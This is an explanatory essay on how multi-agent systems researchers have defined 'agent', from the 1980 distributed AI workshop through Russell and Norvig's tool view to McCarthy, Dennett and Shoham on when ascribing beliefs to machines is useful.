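# Agency as an analytic tool in multi-agent systems research

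## What do researchers in distributed AI mean by an agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that perceives its environment and acts on it, usually in pursuit of goals. Researchers have used the word for robots, thermostats, programs that buy and sell goods and, more recently, programs in which a large language model selects the next action. Agency is the property people ascribe to a system when they call it an agent.

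Distributed AI began around 1980 as the study of problem solving by several interacting programs, and multi-agent systems research grew out of it. Both fields depend on the word "agent" more than most, but neither has ever agreed on exactly what an agent is. In a widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig treat the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

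### Several problem solvers instead of one

In June 1980, 22 researchers met at Endicott House for a three-day workshop, the first on distributed AI. *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* (Davis, 1980) acknowledges that their views varied widely, even on what the topic was. They shared an interest in problems for which a single machine seemed the wrong choice. A group at Carnegie Mellon wanted to track a moving vehicle with an array of microphones. Such an array can produce more data than any central computer can take in, so each station has to interpret its own data and pass on its conclusions. A group at the RAND Corporation was comparing ways to divide air traffic control among processors, with one for each region of airspace, each aircraft, or each plan. There was also a hope that coordinating twenty medium-sized machines might be easier than building one machine twenty times as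 large.

Nils Nilsson of SRI International addressed the obvious objection that nobody had yet built one artificial intelligence, let alone several. He replied that a sufficiently intelligent system might be so complex that it could work only as many loosely coupled parts. He also expected work on programs that reason about each other's beliefs and plans to show how a program could reason about its own.

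The contract net, which Davis presented with Reid Smith, illustrates what the interacting units had to do. A node (one computer in the network) receives a problem too big for it and divides the problem into pieces. It keeps one piece and broadcasts an announcement of the others. Idle nodes compare announcements and bid on the tasks that suit them. The first node picks the best bid, and the winner may then split its own task and announce the parts in turn. Each node therefore weighs offers and makes its own choice. Davis contrasted this with ordinary distributed processing, where a central site did most of the work and the remote machines mainly collected data.

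All these nodes served one task, and Davis assumed they would be "perfectly willing to accommodate one another". Over the following decade, part of the field dropped that assumption. The announcement of a 1991 workshop in Kaiserslautern, *Modeling Autonomous Agents and Multi Agent Worlds*, contrasts the common global goal of classical distributed AI with agents that each have their own goals and may compete. For a while researchers used "distributed problem solving" for work on dividing up a shared problem and "multi-agent systems" for work on how separate agents coordinate, but the distinction did not last. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) reports that the second label had come to cover every system of several more or less autonomous components, and Weiß, in the prologue to the textbook *Multiagent Systems* (1999), uses "multiagent system"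 and "DAI system" as synonyms.

Both fields needed a name for units that had little in common physically. The 1980 report calls them nodes, processors, machines and problem solvers, but Kurt Konolige and Nilsson call them agents in their contribution to it. "Node" refers to a place in a network and "processor" to a piece of hardware, while Konolige and Nilsson wanted each unit to represent what the others believed and to plan in a world that the others kept changing. "Agent" suited that role without specifying what the unit was made of.

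Nwana's 1996 survey, *Software Agents*, also traced the concept back to the actor model of Carl Hewitt, a computer scientist at MIT who in 1977 had proposed self-contained, interacting units that all run at the same time. The word "agent" was so loosely defined that by 1994 people were applying it to anything from human beings to single rules in a program, as Durfee and Rosenschein (1994) observed in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*.

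### An email program described as an agent

The basic vocabulary is easiest to learn from an example, such as a program that manages a person's email. Maes and Kozierok built an early one, a "mail clerk", at the MIT Media Laboratory and described it in *Learning Interface Agents* (1993).

The *environment* is everything the agent senses or affects that lies outside the boundary drawn around it. The mail clerk's environment is the mailbox, the folders and the user. The program *senses* things such as a message's sender, recipients and subject keywords, and whether the user has read it or replied. It *acts* by, for example, moving a message to a folder. Its *goal* is to handle mail as this particular user would.

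A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The mail clerk's policy relies on memory. Whenever the user acts on a message, the program stores a description of the situation and the user's action. When a new message arrives, the program finds, say, the five most similar stored situations and predicts the action they best support. If the user nearly always files messages from one mailing list in one folder, the program predicts that the user will file the next one there too.

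Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the same 1999 textbook, puts this in general form. Let $P$ be the set of percepts, meaning the different inputs that an agent's sensors can deliver, and $A$ the set of actions open to it. The policy is then a function

$$\textit{action}: P^* \to A$$

where $P^*$ is the set of all sequences of percepts. The function takes the whole history of what the agent has perceived so far and returns one action. Some agents ignore history and respond only to the present, and Wooldridge calls these purely reactive. A thermostat is his example: if the room is too cold it switches the heating on, whatever happened an hour ago. The mail clerk is different, since what it does with today's message depends on weeks or months of watching the user.

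Two further functions describe how an agent interacts with its environment. Perception is a function $\textit{see}: S \to P$ from environment states to percepts, and it can lose information. An email program that reads only the headers receives the same percept from two messages with identical headers and different contents, so it cannot treat them differently. The environment's response is a function $\textit{env}: S \times A \to \wp(S)$, which maps a state and an action to the *set* of states that could follow, because an agent influences its environment without fully controlling it. For example, a forwarded message may arrive or bounce, and the designer has to prepare for both.

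### The weak and strong notions of agency

These terms describe how an agent relates to its surroundings, but they do not determine which systems count as agents. They fit the thermostat as well as they fit the mail clerk. Hewitt, who had also presented work at the 1980 workshop, said at the thirteenth meeting in the series in 1994 that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses mainstream AI.

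In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) report the remark and respond by distinguishing two uses of the term. The weak notion of agency, which they thought relatively uncontroversial, applies to a computer system with four properties: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness.

*Autonomy* means that the system operates without the direct intervention of people or other systems and has some kind of control over its actions and internal state. The mail clerk's user decided how much autonomy it had. The program computed a confidence level for each prediction. Above a "tell-me" threshold it suggested the action to the user, and above a higher "do-it" threshold it acted without asking. The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and could set them higher for actions that are hard to reverse. Wooldridge explains control over one's own actions by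 contrasting agents with the "objects" of object-oriented programming, which hold data and procedures. When one object calls another's public procedure, the procedure runs, whereas an agent that receives a request may refuse it. For example, if a colleague's email program asks for a copy of a message, an autonomous email program can decline to send it.

*Social ability* means interacting with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of shared language. A 1995 MIT News article, *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, described the Media Lab's email agent Maxims and reported that agents at the lab could consult one another over a bulletin board about what to do in a given situation. Over time they also learned which other agents were good sources. Wooldridge requires more than exchanging data, which millions of computers do every day. The harder case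 is dealing with parties who do not share one's goals, as when two email programs have to schedule a meeting for owners who both want to keep their mornings free.

*Reactivity* means perceiving the environment and responding in time to changes in it. A program that sorts the inbox at midnight, however accurately, has failed to do this if a message arrives moving tomorrow's meeting to this afternoon.

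*Pro-activeness* means goal-directed behaviour in which the system takes the initiative. Wooldridge and Jennings open their article by imagining an assistant program that notices an email accepting its user's paper for a conference, tells the user and, unprompted, starts searching databases for travel options. Wooldridge points out that writing a program that pursues a goal is easy, because any ordinary procedure does so. It is harder to combine this with reactivity, so that the assistant carries its search through but drops it if the organisers cancel the conference. In 1999 he considered that problem essentially open.

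Researchers still use this list to assess language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions, usually by calling tools in a loop. They disagree about which property is lacking. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) finds that such systems have reactivity and social ability, and that their planning shows some pro-activeness, but it questions their autonomy because the model relies on prompts. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) finds them lacking in pro-activeness, because current agents and their benchmarks mostly assume that a developer has already formulated the task. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because planning for a goal that somebody else has set counts as initiative on a generous reading of the 1995 definition but not on a strict one. The imagined travel assistant shows initiative on either reading.

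Under the strong notion, an agent has these four properties and is also conceptualised or implemented using concepts normally applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings write that many AI researchers reserve the word "agent" for such systems. Some researchers went further and worked on emotional agents, or gave their programs a cartoon face.

"Conceptualise or implement" covers two different situations. Mental terms may serve only to describe a program, as when one says that the mail clerk *believes* the user wants a message in a certain folder, though its memory holds only stored examples and numerical weights. Researchers have also built these concepts into the software itself. In the belief-desire-intention architecture, as Jennings and colleagues explain it, the program keeps separate records of its information about the environment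 (beliefs), the states of affairs it might bring about (desires) and those it has committed resources to (intentions), and it acts by repeatedly updating all three. An email assistant built this way would store an entry for the intention to book a flight.

*Active Inference* (2026) reports that AI researchers inherited the weak notion of agency rather than the strong one, with the emphasis on autonomy and goal-directedness. It argues that this makes the concept too thin for how people now want to use it.

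### Whether the disagreement matters

Wooldridge and Jennings reasoned that if many people are building interesting and useful applications, it hardly matters that they disagree about how to define "agent". AI had also made progress for decades without a definition of intelligence. But they worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term, used so loosely that it confuses the research community.

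Nwana complained in 1996 that overuse of the word "agent" hid the differences between the kinds of research it described. Wooldridge (1999), in *Diversity and agent technology*, counted at least four schools that used it. Distributed AI researchers meant cooperating problem solvers, interface designers meant software assistants, a third group meant programs that move themselves from one computer to another, and roboticists meant robots that make their own decisions. He conceded that a newcomer might conclude the term had become "utterly devoid of meaning". He was most troubled that people were attaching the word to papers and grant proposals that had little to do with agents, presumably because it helped to win support. He thought this could make other computer scientists cynical about the field. But he also saw the diversity as a strength. In his view, expert systems, the fashionable AI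 of the 1980s, had suffered because outsiders identified them with a single technique, and agents did not face that risk. He took the concept's spread through so many fields as a sign that it was in some sense right.

In his textbook chapter of the same year, Wooldridge wrote that researchers generally accept that autonomy is central to agency but agree on little else, partly because the importance of other attributes varies with the application. His example is learning, which matters more than anything in some applications and is undesirable in others. The mail clerk is useless until it has learned its user's habits, but the operators of an air traffic control system might well want it to keep behaving exactly as it did in testing.

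Even researchers who agree that agents are autonomous can mean different things by the word. Jennings and colleagues mean that an agent acts without direct intervention. They note that others use the word in a stronger sense that requires learning from experience, as Russell and Norvig do. Weiß gives both explanations within two pages. The thermostat is autonomous in Jennings and colleagues' sense but not in Russell and Norvig's.

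Whether a program counts as an agent can depend on which definition is used. The Unix program xbiff watches a user's incoming mail and changes an icon on the screen when something new arrives. Wooldridge's chapter lists it as an example of an agent. A year earlier, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge had said it was not an agent because it cannot act flexibly, by which they meant being responsive, pro-active and social. Wooldridge's view of what xbiff does had not changed, but the earlier article requires flexibility of every agent, while his chapter requires it only of an *intelligent* agent.

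## What does it mean to call agency a tool for analysing systems?

Wooldridge and his co-authors could reach opposite verdicts on whether xbiff is an agent because they used "agent" to sort programs into two groups. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) instead call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides everything into agents and non-agents. They define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors, such as hands or motors.

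They follow this remark with an example, a clock, but do not argue for it. A reader has to work out what the remark commits them to from the definition, the examples and how they use the word elsewhere.

### "Can be viewed as"

Many definitions state what a thing must be like, but the word "viewed" makes this one depend on how a thing can be described. A system qualifies if somebody can describe it as perceiving its surroundings and acting on them. The word "can" means that one workable description is enough, even if better ones exist. The definition places no condition on the system's internal workings, so it covers a person with eyes and hands, a robot with cameras and motors, and a program whose percepts and actions are strings of bits.

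Definitions of an agent can easily omit the idea that agency is a tool for analysing systems. In lecture notes to accompany the chapter, Holden (2005), in *Agents*, defines an agent as "any device that can sense and act upon its environment", which invites readers to ask whether a given device really senses anything. Yet Holden also introduces agents as "a way of speaking about a wide range of AI systems", which is closer to the original. Even Russell and Norvig leave the idea out of their chapter summary, where they describe an agent as "something that perceives and acts in an environment". This is probably shorthand, but anyone who reads only the short version will take agency for a property that systems either have or lack.

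### A clock and a square-root function

Russell and Norvig write that one can think of a clock as just an inanimate object or as a simple agent. As an agent, it acts by moving its hands or displaying digits, and most clocks always do the right thing. Russell and Norvig call the clock a "degenerate" agent because its percept sequence is empty.

Wooldridge's definition of a policy, as a function from percept sequences to actions, makes this more precise. A clock has no percepts, so the only possible sequence is the empty one, and the function can return only one action. That works if the action is "keep the hands turning at this rate", but not if the actions are "show 3:15" and "show 3:16", because the output would have to vary while the input stayed the same. So anyone who describes even a clock as an agent has to decide what counts as an action.

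Russell and Norvig then imagine that the owner travels to Australia from California and brings the clock along. Ideally its hands would move back by six hours without anyone's help, but ordinary clocks can't do this, and nobody blames them for it. By the chapter's definition, what is rational for an agent depends on four things: the performance measure (the standard of success), what the agent has perceived so far, what it knows about its environment, and the actions it can perform. An ideal rational agent takes the action with the best expected score on the performance measure, given its percepts and built-in knowledge. The clock has perceived nothing of the journey, so it can show the wrong time and still be acting rationally.

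Here the agent description has some use. It separates a failure to obtain information from a failure to use it. Better gears would not help the travelling clock, but a receiver for local time signals would. (One of the authors confesses in a footnote to a small thrill when his computer successfully resets itself for daylight saving time.)

The chapter's other very simple agent is the square-root function on a calculator. Its percepts are the keystrokes that enter a number $x$, and its action is to display a number $z$. Russell and Norvig specify its correct behaviour with an *ideal mapping*, which gives the action an agent ought to take for each possible percept sequence. For a positive $x$, the right action is to display the positive $z$ whose square equals $x$, accurate to about 15 decimal places.

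A designer could store the answers in a vast table. The chapter instead prints a few lines of code that use Newton's method. The program starts with the guess $z = 1$ and repeatedly replaces $z$ with

$$z - \frac{z^2 - x}{2z}$$

until $z^2$ is within $10^{-15}$ of $x$. For $x = 2$, the guesses run 1, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142, and soon settle.

Russell and Norvig cite this agent to show that a system can perform well without explicit knowledge of the standard it meets. A table containing only pairs of numbers would have been a cleaner example, because the program's stopping test comes fairly close to stating the goal. But the table and the program implement the same mapping, so an observer who sees only keystrokes and displays cannot tell them apart. Russell and Norvig note in a footnote to the chapter that goals need not be "represented within the agent". They describe the measure by which people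 will judge the design.

### Who sets the standard of success

If the goal is not inside the agent, someone else has to supply it. Russell and Norvig consider asking the agent how satisfied it is with its own performance, but reject the idea because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. They propose instead that "we as outside observers establish a standard" of success and measure the agent against it.

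Holden uses a spam filter as an example, which is similar to the mail clerk. Its percepts are the text of messages, and its actions are to send a message to the inbox, delete it or ask for advice. Its goal is to remove spam while letting valid email through. One possible rule deletes any message that contains both "gambling" and "online". Suppose the rule deletes a note from a colleague who studies online gambling. The program has run as written, and the deletion is a mistake only by the standard the designer wrote down separately.

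A rational agent can become irrational when only the standard for judging it changes. In the third edition of the textbook (2010), Russell and Norvig describe a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its current square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt, and otherwise it moves to the other square. Suppose it earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean. No other agent then has a higher expected score, so the robot is rational. If the observer deducts a point for every move, the same robot does badly, because it keeps moving after both squares are clean.

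According to the fourth edition (2020), humans have preferences of their own, so their rationality concerns success from their own point of view. Machines have no preferences of their own in this account, and the performance measure is "initially at least, in the mind of the designer" or of the users.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Autonomy is the one property in the 1995 chapter that concerns where an agent's behaviour comes from. Suppose the clock's manufacturer had known the date of the trip to Australia and built in a mechanism to adjust the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time on arrival, but Russell and Norvig write that the intelligence would seem to belong to its designer. They call a system autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience".

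The phrase "to the extent that" allows for degrees of autonomy. An agent that looks up every action in a table its designer filled in has no autonomy. The dung beetle has little, because if someone removes the ball of dung it is carrying to plug its nest, it carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest anyway. An agent with complete autonomy from the start would have neither experience nor built-in knowledge, so it could only act at random. Russell and Norvig therefore recommend giving an agent some initial knowledge and the ability to learn.

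By this standard, Maes and Kozierok's mail clerk gains autonomy as its memory fills with examples of what its user does. If the user set the "do-it" threshold so high that the program never acted without asking, it would lose most of its autonomy in Jennings and colleagues' sense but none in Russell and Norvig's.

Russell and Norvig also don't require an agent to be autonomous, whereas the weak notion of agency does. They call the table-driven program an agent even though they say it has no autonomy.

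### What changed in later editions

The fourth edition repeats the sentence about the tool word for word, and the definition is almost unchanged. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes the 1995 and 2020 versions side by side, and the only real difference is that "effectors" became "actuators". The paper omits "through sensors" from its quotation of the 2020 version, but the book still includes those words.

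The text around the sentence has changed more. In 1995 the sentence came after the definition of an ideal rational agent. By the third edition, Russell and Norvig had moved it ahead of any discussion of rationality, so that it reads as a comment on the definition of an agent. They had also replaced the clock with a hand-held calculator. They write that one could view the calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator".

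That verdict is less favourable than the one in the first edition, which used a calculator's square-root function as an example of an agent. The two can be reconciled by considering the purpose of the description. In 1995 it helped students understand what an ideal mapping is, even though it could teach them little about calculators.

In the preface to the second edition, Russell and Norvig define AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions. If clocks and calculators are agents, AI would seem to include clockmaking. They respond in the revised passage of the fourth edition that all engineering can, in a sense, be seen as designing artefacts that interact with the world. They place AI at the end of the spectrum where the artefacts have significant computational resources and the task requires nontrivial decisions.

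The opening chapter of the same edition contains a more demanding list. Computer agents "are expected to do more" than ordinary programs: operate autonomously, perceive their environment, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) presents this list as Russell and Norvig's 1995 definition of an AI agent. But in the fourth edition, at least, the same paragraph defines an agent as "just something that acts", and the list only describes what people expect of computer agents. A calculator doesn't meet most of these expectations, but one can still view it as an agent.

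### Three claims that people run together

Calling agency a tool can mean any of the following:

- **(a)** Almost anything can be described as an agent.
- **(b)** The description is worth making only when it helps.
- **(c)** There is no further fact about whether something is an agent.

The 1995 passage supports (a) directly. If a clock with no percepts qualifies as an agent, it is hard to see what would not, given a sufficiently patient observer. Andrea Roli's lecture slides, adapted from the book's own, list thermostats alongside humans and robots. Franklin and Graesser objected that the definition makes every program an agent, and in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* they proposed a notion "clearly distinct from a program". Russell and Norvig could accept that consequence without much discomfort, since they were not trying to separate agents from programs.

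The passage only suggests (b). People use tools for a purpose, but the passage does not state when not to use this one. The 1995 chapter gives a hint later, where Russell and Norvig describe a simulator whose environment includes processes, such as rain, that are "not considered to be agents". Their definition does not exclude rain, but a programmer presumably gains nothing by giving it percepts and a goal.

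The later editions state (b) much more openly, first with the calculator and then with a practical test. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig say they have explained what *may* be viewed as an agent but not what *must* be. Their example is an automated taxi that has to decide whether to treat another vehicle as an agent or as an object that obeys the laws of physics, like a leaf blowing in the wind. They say the choice depends on whether the vehicle's behaviour is "best described as maximizing a performance measure" whose value depends on what the taxi does. A chess opponent clearly passes this test, but a disease does not, since a diagnostic program would not benefit from modelling it as an agent. The computer scientist John McCarthy and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom the 1995 chapter cites, had already asked when such descriptions are useful.

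Neither the 1995 passage nor its later versions establish (c). Russell and Norvig deny that *their* notion draws an absolute line between agents and non-agents, which leaves open whether some other notion could. Similarly, an astronomer can treat a planet as a point to calculate its orbit. Planets still have sizes, even though astronomers can treat almost any body this way and doing so helps only when the body's size makes no difference.

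Somebody could therefore accept (a) and (b) and still hold that only some systems really are agents. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) allows any goals for any agent in its working definition, but notes that stronger definitions require the goals to be somewhat intrinsic to the agent, for example by being in its own interest. A bacterium might meet that requirement, but a clock would fail it however one described the clock, because telling the time serves its owner.

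Dennett comes closer to (c), at least as *Agents and Devices* (2018) reads him, because he proposes that agents differ from non-agents in how people explain them. The textbook's reliance on an outside observer's standard fits that view, but other parts of the textbook fit less well. If people have preferences of their own and machines do not, according to the fourth edition, then that difference does not depend on who is describing them. Autonomy is also partly independent of the observer. Once somebody has settled what counts as a system's percepts, how far its past percepts shape what it does is a factual question. Russell and Norvig never try to reconcile these points with (c), and they did not need to, because designing programs requires only (a) and (b).

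## When is it useful to ascribe beliefs and goals to a machine?

Russell and Norvig's tool view has a precedent in an older argument about whether machines can have beliefs. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, preferred to consider mental qualities one at a time instead of asking whether a machine has a mind. He also distinguished legitimate ascriptions from useful ones. Ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate*, he wrote, when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and *useful* when it helps somebody understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

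Ascribing beliefs and goals to a machine can be legitimate without being very useful. McCarthy thought ascription was most straightforward for machines whose structure is known, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure is very incompletely known.

### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy's example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, and none about its own beliefs.

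McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he defended doing so partly "as a provocation". The claim did provoke the philosopher John Searle, who called it his all-time favourite in the literature of exaggerated claims for the computer, as quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). Searle was attacking the legitimacy of the ascription, whereas McCarthy had already conceded most of the possible objections to its usefulness.

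McCarthy found some benefit in ascribing beliefs to thermostats. They measure temperature by different mechanisms, but the same three beliefs describe them all. Ascribing beliefs also helps in diagnosing faults. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken. The system had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Thinking in terms of beliefs let him distinguish a machine with wrong information from one that could not carry out the right action, though it did not locate the stuck valve.

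Anyone who ascribes beliefs to a machine, even a thermostat, needs a way to rule out the wrong ones. McCarthy writes $B(s, p)$ for the statement that a machine in state $s$ believes the sentence $p$, and he gives criteria for judging a whole assignment $B$ rather than defining each belief separately. The beliefs should include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, be as consistent as possible and change sensibly as new input arrives. Together with the machine's goals, they should account for what it does. If two assignments account for the behaviour equally well, the more economical one is better, so a stone that never changes or does anything gets no beliefs. McCarthy also found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats, so he concluded that complexity is not what matters.

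### Why the source code is not enough

A programmer with the complete listing of a program could work out what it will do by simulating it, without ever mentioning beliefs. McCarthy gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs anyway:

- The programmer may know the program but be unable to observe its current state, and beliefs may be the easiest way to express what they can find out about it.
- A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or the programmer may not know enough about the environment to run one.
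- Beliefs may support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.
- The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
- The designer probably had something like them in mind, so they help with debugging.
- They may be the best way to state how one program differs from another.

His most convincing example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. When one person's program never gets its turn, a maintainer can ask what the system believes about it. The system may believe that the person has nothing to run, that the program has just had a turn, that the person has used up their allowance of computer time, or that the program needs something the system cannot supply. The maintainer can often test these hypotheses while knowing little about how the system works.

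McCarthy calls all six reasons "epistemological", meaning that they arise from limits on what people can find out and calculate. This leaves open whether the reasons would still apply if those limits changed.

### Three ways to predict a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had reached similar views earlier. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three stances that a person can take towards a system to predict its behaviour.

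From the *physical stance*, an observer predicts a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. People treat the weather this way, as *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books explains. From the *design stance*, the observer ignores the physical details and assumes that the system will do what its designer built it to do. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's instructions. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

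Maes and Kozierok's mail clerk shows how the stances differ. From the physical stance, an observer would follow currents through the computer's circuits. From the design stance, the observer would say that the program compares a new message with stored examples and copies what the user did in the closest ones. From the intentional stance, the observer would say that the program wants to file the message as its user would and believes that the message belongs in the folder for a certain mailing list. Predicting from the intentional stance that the program will file the message there takes the least effort and doesn't require knowing how the program works. But this prediction assumes that the program is good at its job, so it fails if a bug makes the program misread the sender's address. To predict that failure, the observer has to return to the design stance.

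McCarthy thought his reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines were very close to Dennett's. He was more interested in which beliefs to ascribe to which machine, and he suspected that Dennett had credited chess programs with too much. He thought the programs of the time had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and that this explained many of their weaknesses.

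### A very cooperative light switch

Shoham's *Agent-oriented programming* (1993) proposes writing programs in terms of beliefs and commitments. It applies the intentional stance to a light switch, describing it as a "very cooperative" agent that can transmit current at will. In this description, the switch transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to, and only then, and we communicate our desires by flicking it.

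Describing a light switch as an agent with beliefs and goals is coherent and fits everything the switch does. Shoham objects that "it does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to have a simpler description. We do not understand robots, people and (arguably) operating systems that well, so mental terms are often the most convenient way to describe them.

Shoham defines an agent as anything whose state somebody views as made up of mental components such as beliefs and commitments, and concludes that agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer". But he does not think programmers may choose mental labels arbitrarily, because they could then swap "belief" and "commitment", or call them F112 and F358. To justify calling part of a machine a belief, he requires a precise theory of belief that roughly matches ordinary usage, a demonstration that the part obeys the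 theory, and a demonstration that the theory is of real use in analysing or designing the machine. The light switch fails the last requirement most obviously.

An example from distributed computing meets all three. Researchers who study how networked processors coordinate naturally say things like "processor A does not yet know that the network is back up, and B knows this, so B will not send the next message". They adopted a logic of knowledge to make such reasoning exact and to prove that their protocols work. In principle they could have replaced every "knows" with a statement about the processors' states, but Shoham argues that the statements would have become complicated and the intuition would have been lost.

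### Knowledge in a logic gate

One can also use the logic in that example to ask how simple a machine can be and still count as knowing something. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, notes that AI researchers usually counted a machine as knowing a fact only if it stored the fact as a sentence or could derive it from stored sentences, a standard by which most simple machines know nothing.

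Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, define knowledge instead as a correlation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment. Let $w$ be a possible state of the whole world and $s(w)$ the machine's own state in it. In the standard form of this definition,

$$\text{the machine knows } p \text{ in } w \iff p \text{ is true in every possible } w' \text{ with } s(w') = s(w).$$

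An AND gate is a circuit element whose output is on exactly when both its inputs are on. In every possible situation where the output is on, both inputs are on, so the gate can then be said to know that they are. When the output is off, the gate can be said to know that at least one input is off, but not which one. Rosenschein and Kaelbling analyse circuits this way, modelling gates and delays as agents in a multi-agent system and tracing how information flows among them.

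The definition satisfies the rules of S5, a standard logic of knowledge. Whatever the machine knows is true, and it knows what it does and does not know. It also knows everything that follows from what it knows, including every truth of logic. Logicians call this property *logical omniscience*, and it is odd to ascribe it to a gate.

Seel (1991), in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems*, argues that a machine's logical omniscience stops seeming odd once we remember that the observer is doing the reasoning. The observer uses the logic to describe the machine and may have to deduce a great deal, while the machine just changes state and, in Seel's words, "satisfies the logic, but doesn't use it".

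Seel's account starts with an observer who can see what a simple automaton and its environment do, but not their internal states. The observer also knows some rules about how each behaves. Seel developed the account for an agent in a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal can learn to get a reward. Suppose the box has two levers, only one of which delivers food, and that under the rules the agent will keep pressing whichever lever has fed it. At first the observer must consider many possible histories, some with food behind the left lever and some with food behind the right. If the agent guesses wrong, the observer can say it made an error. Each event rules out some histories. Once the left lever has delivered food, the agent presses it again in all the remaining histories, and the observer can say that the agent has learned which lever to press.

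Seel proved that this shrinking set of histories has the structure that a logic of knowledge requires, so an observer can talk about what the agent knows without contradiction. His thesis, *Agent theories and architectures* (Seel, 1989), describes a single agent in a Skinner box as a mechanism, as a pattern of behaviour, and as something with beliefs and desires. *The Intentional Description of Reactive Systems* (Seel, 2010) presents the result as explaining why a casual observer can correctly say that a robot fell over because "it didn't know there was a hole there", while the engineers who built it give a quite different explanation.

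These results show that mental descriptions of very simple machines can be consistent, but not that they are useful. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, show that the properties of this kind of knowledge depend "crucially, and in subtle ways" on what the observer assumes about the system. If the analyst assumes that the AND gate's output can jam in the "on" position, an "on" output no longer guarantees anything about the inputs, so the analyst can ascribe less knowledge to the gate even if it never jams.

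### From a useful description to a definition

Wooldridge and Jennings used this work in 1995 to define an agent. In *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, they had already found other definitions inadequate. Defining an agent as anything that acts autonomously and rationally would include a transistor. Requiring it to reason with symbols would exclude transistors, but also Rodney Brooks's robots, which performed impressively without such reasoning.

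Wooldridge and Jennings accepted from Seel and from Rosenschein and Kaelbling that the intentional stance applies to "more or less anything", so it cannot by itself distinguish agents from other systems. They combined it with Shoham's point that a light switch can be coherently described as an agent, but that doing so is not useful because we have a simpler mechanical description. They therefore defined an agent as a system "whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance".

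Wooldridge and Jennings go beyond the tool view by using the benefit of a description to determine what *is* an agent. Russell and Norvig use it only to decide when something is worth *viewing* as an agent. By Wooldridge and Jennings's criterion, the light switch is not an agent. Neither is the thermostat, since McCarthy admits that beliefs are unnecessary for understanding it. Yet Wooldridge used the thermostat as an example of an agent four years after his paper with Jennings.

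One difficulty with this criterion is that the simplest description available to one person may not be available to another. Wooldridge and Jennings themselves say that, roughly, the more we know about a system, the less we need to explain it in mental terms. Shoham notes that children of about four to six may say that clouds move because they follow us around, and stop saying so as they grow older, although the clouds have not changed. A user of the mail clerk may find it simplest to say that the program believes a message belongs in a certain folder, whereas Maes and Kozierok could just as easily say that it found five similar messages there. Under the criterion, the program seems to be an agent for its user but not for its makers, and it could stop being one for a user who learned from their paper how it works.

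Wooldridge and Jennings argue that complete knowledge of a complex system may be no help in practice. Someone with a full technical description of a computer would still not use it to explain why a menu appears when they click on an icon. That is true, but it is a poor example of the intentional stance. "Clicking the icon opens the menu" is an explanation from the design stance, because it describes what the designers built the interface to do and mentions no beliefs or desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* also treats everyday computer use as a case of the design stance. McCarthy's time-sharing system would have been a better example, because hypotheses about what that system believes do help to find a fault.

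McCarthy also makes a stronger argument, using John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell is on if exactly three of its neighbours were on, stays as it was if exactly two were, and is off otherwise. One can build entire computers out of these cells, and McCarthy imagines robots built this way that compete and cooperate, and that know both their world's one law and its initial state. They could simulate their world, but only more slowly than it runs, so they would never catch up with the present. There can be no general shortcut either, since a robot that had one could predict its own next move and then do something else. McCarthy claims that a successful robot would have to predict the others by ascribing beliefs and purposes to them, though he admits he has no idea how to prove this.

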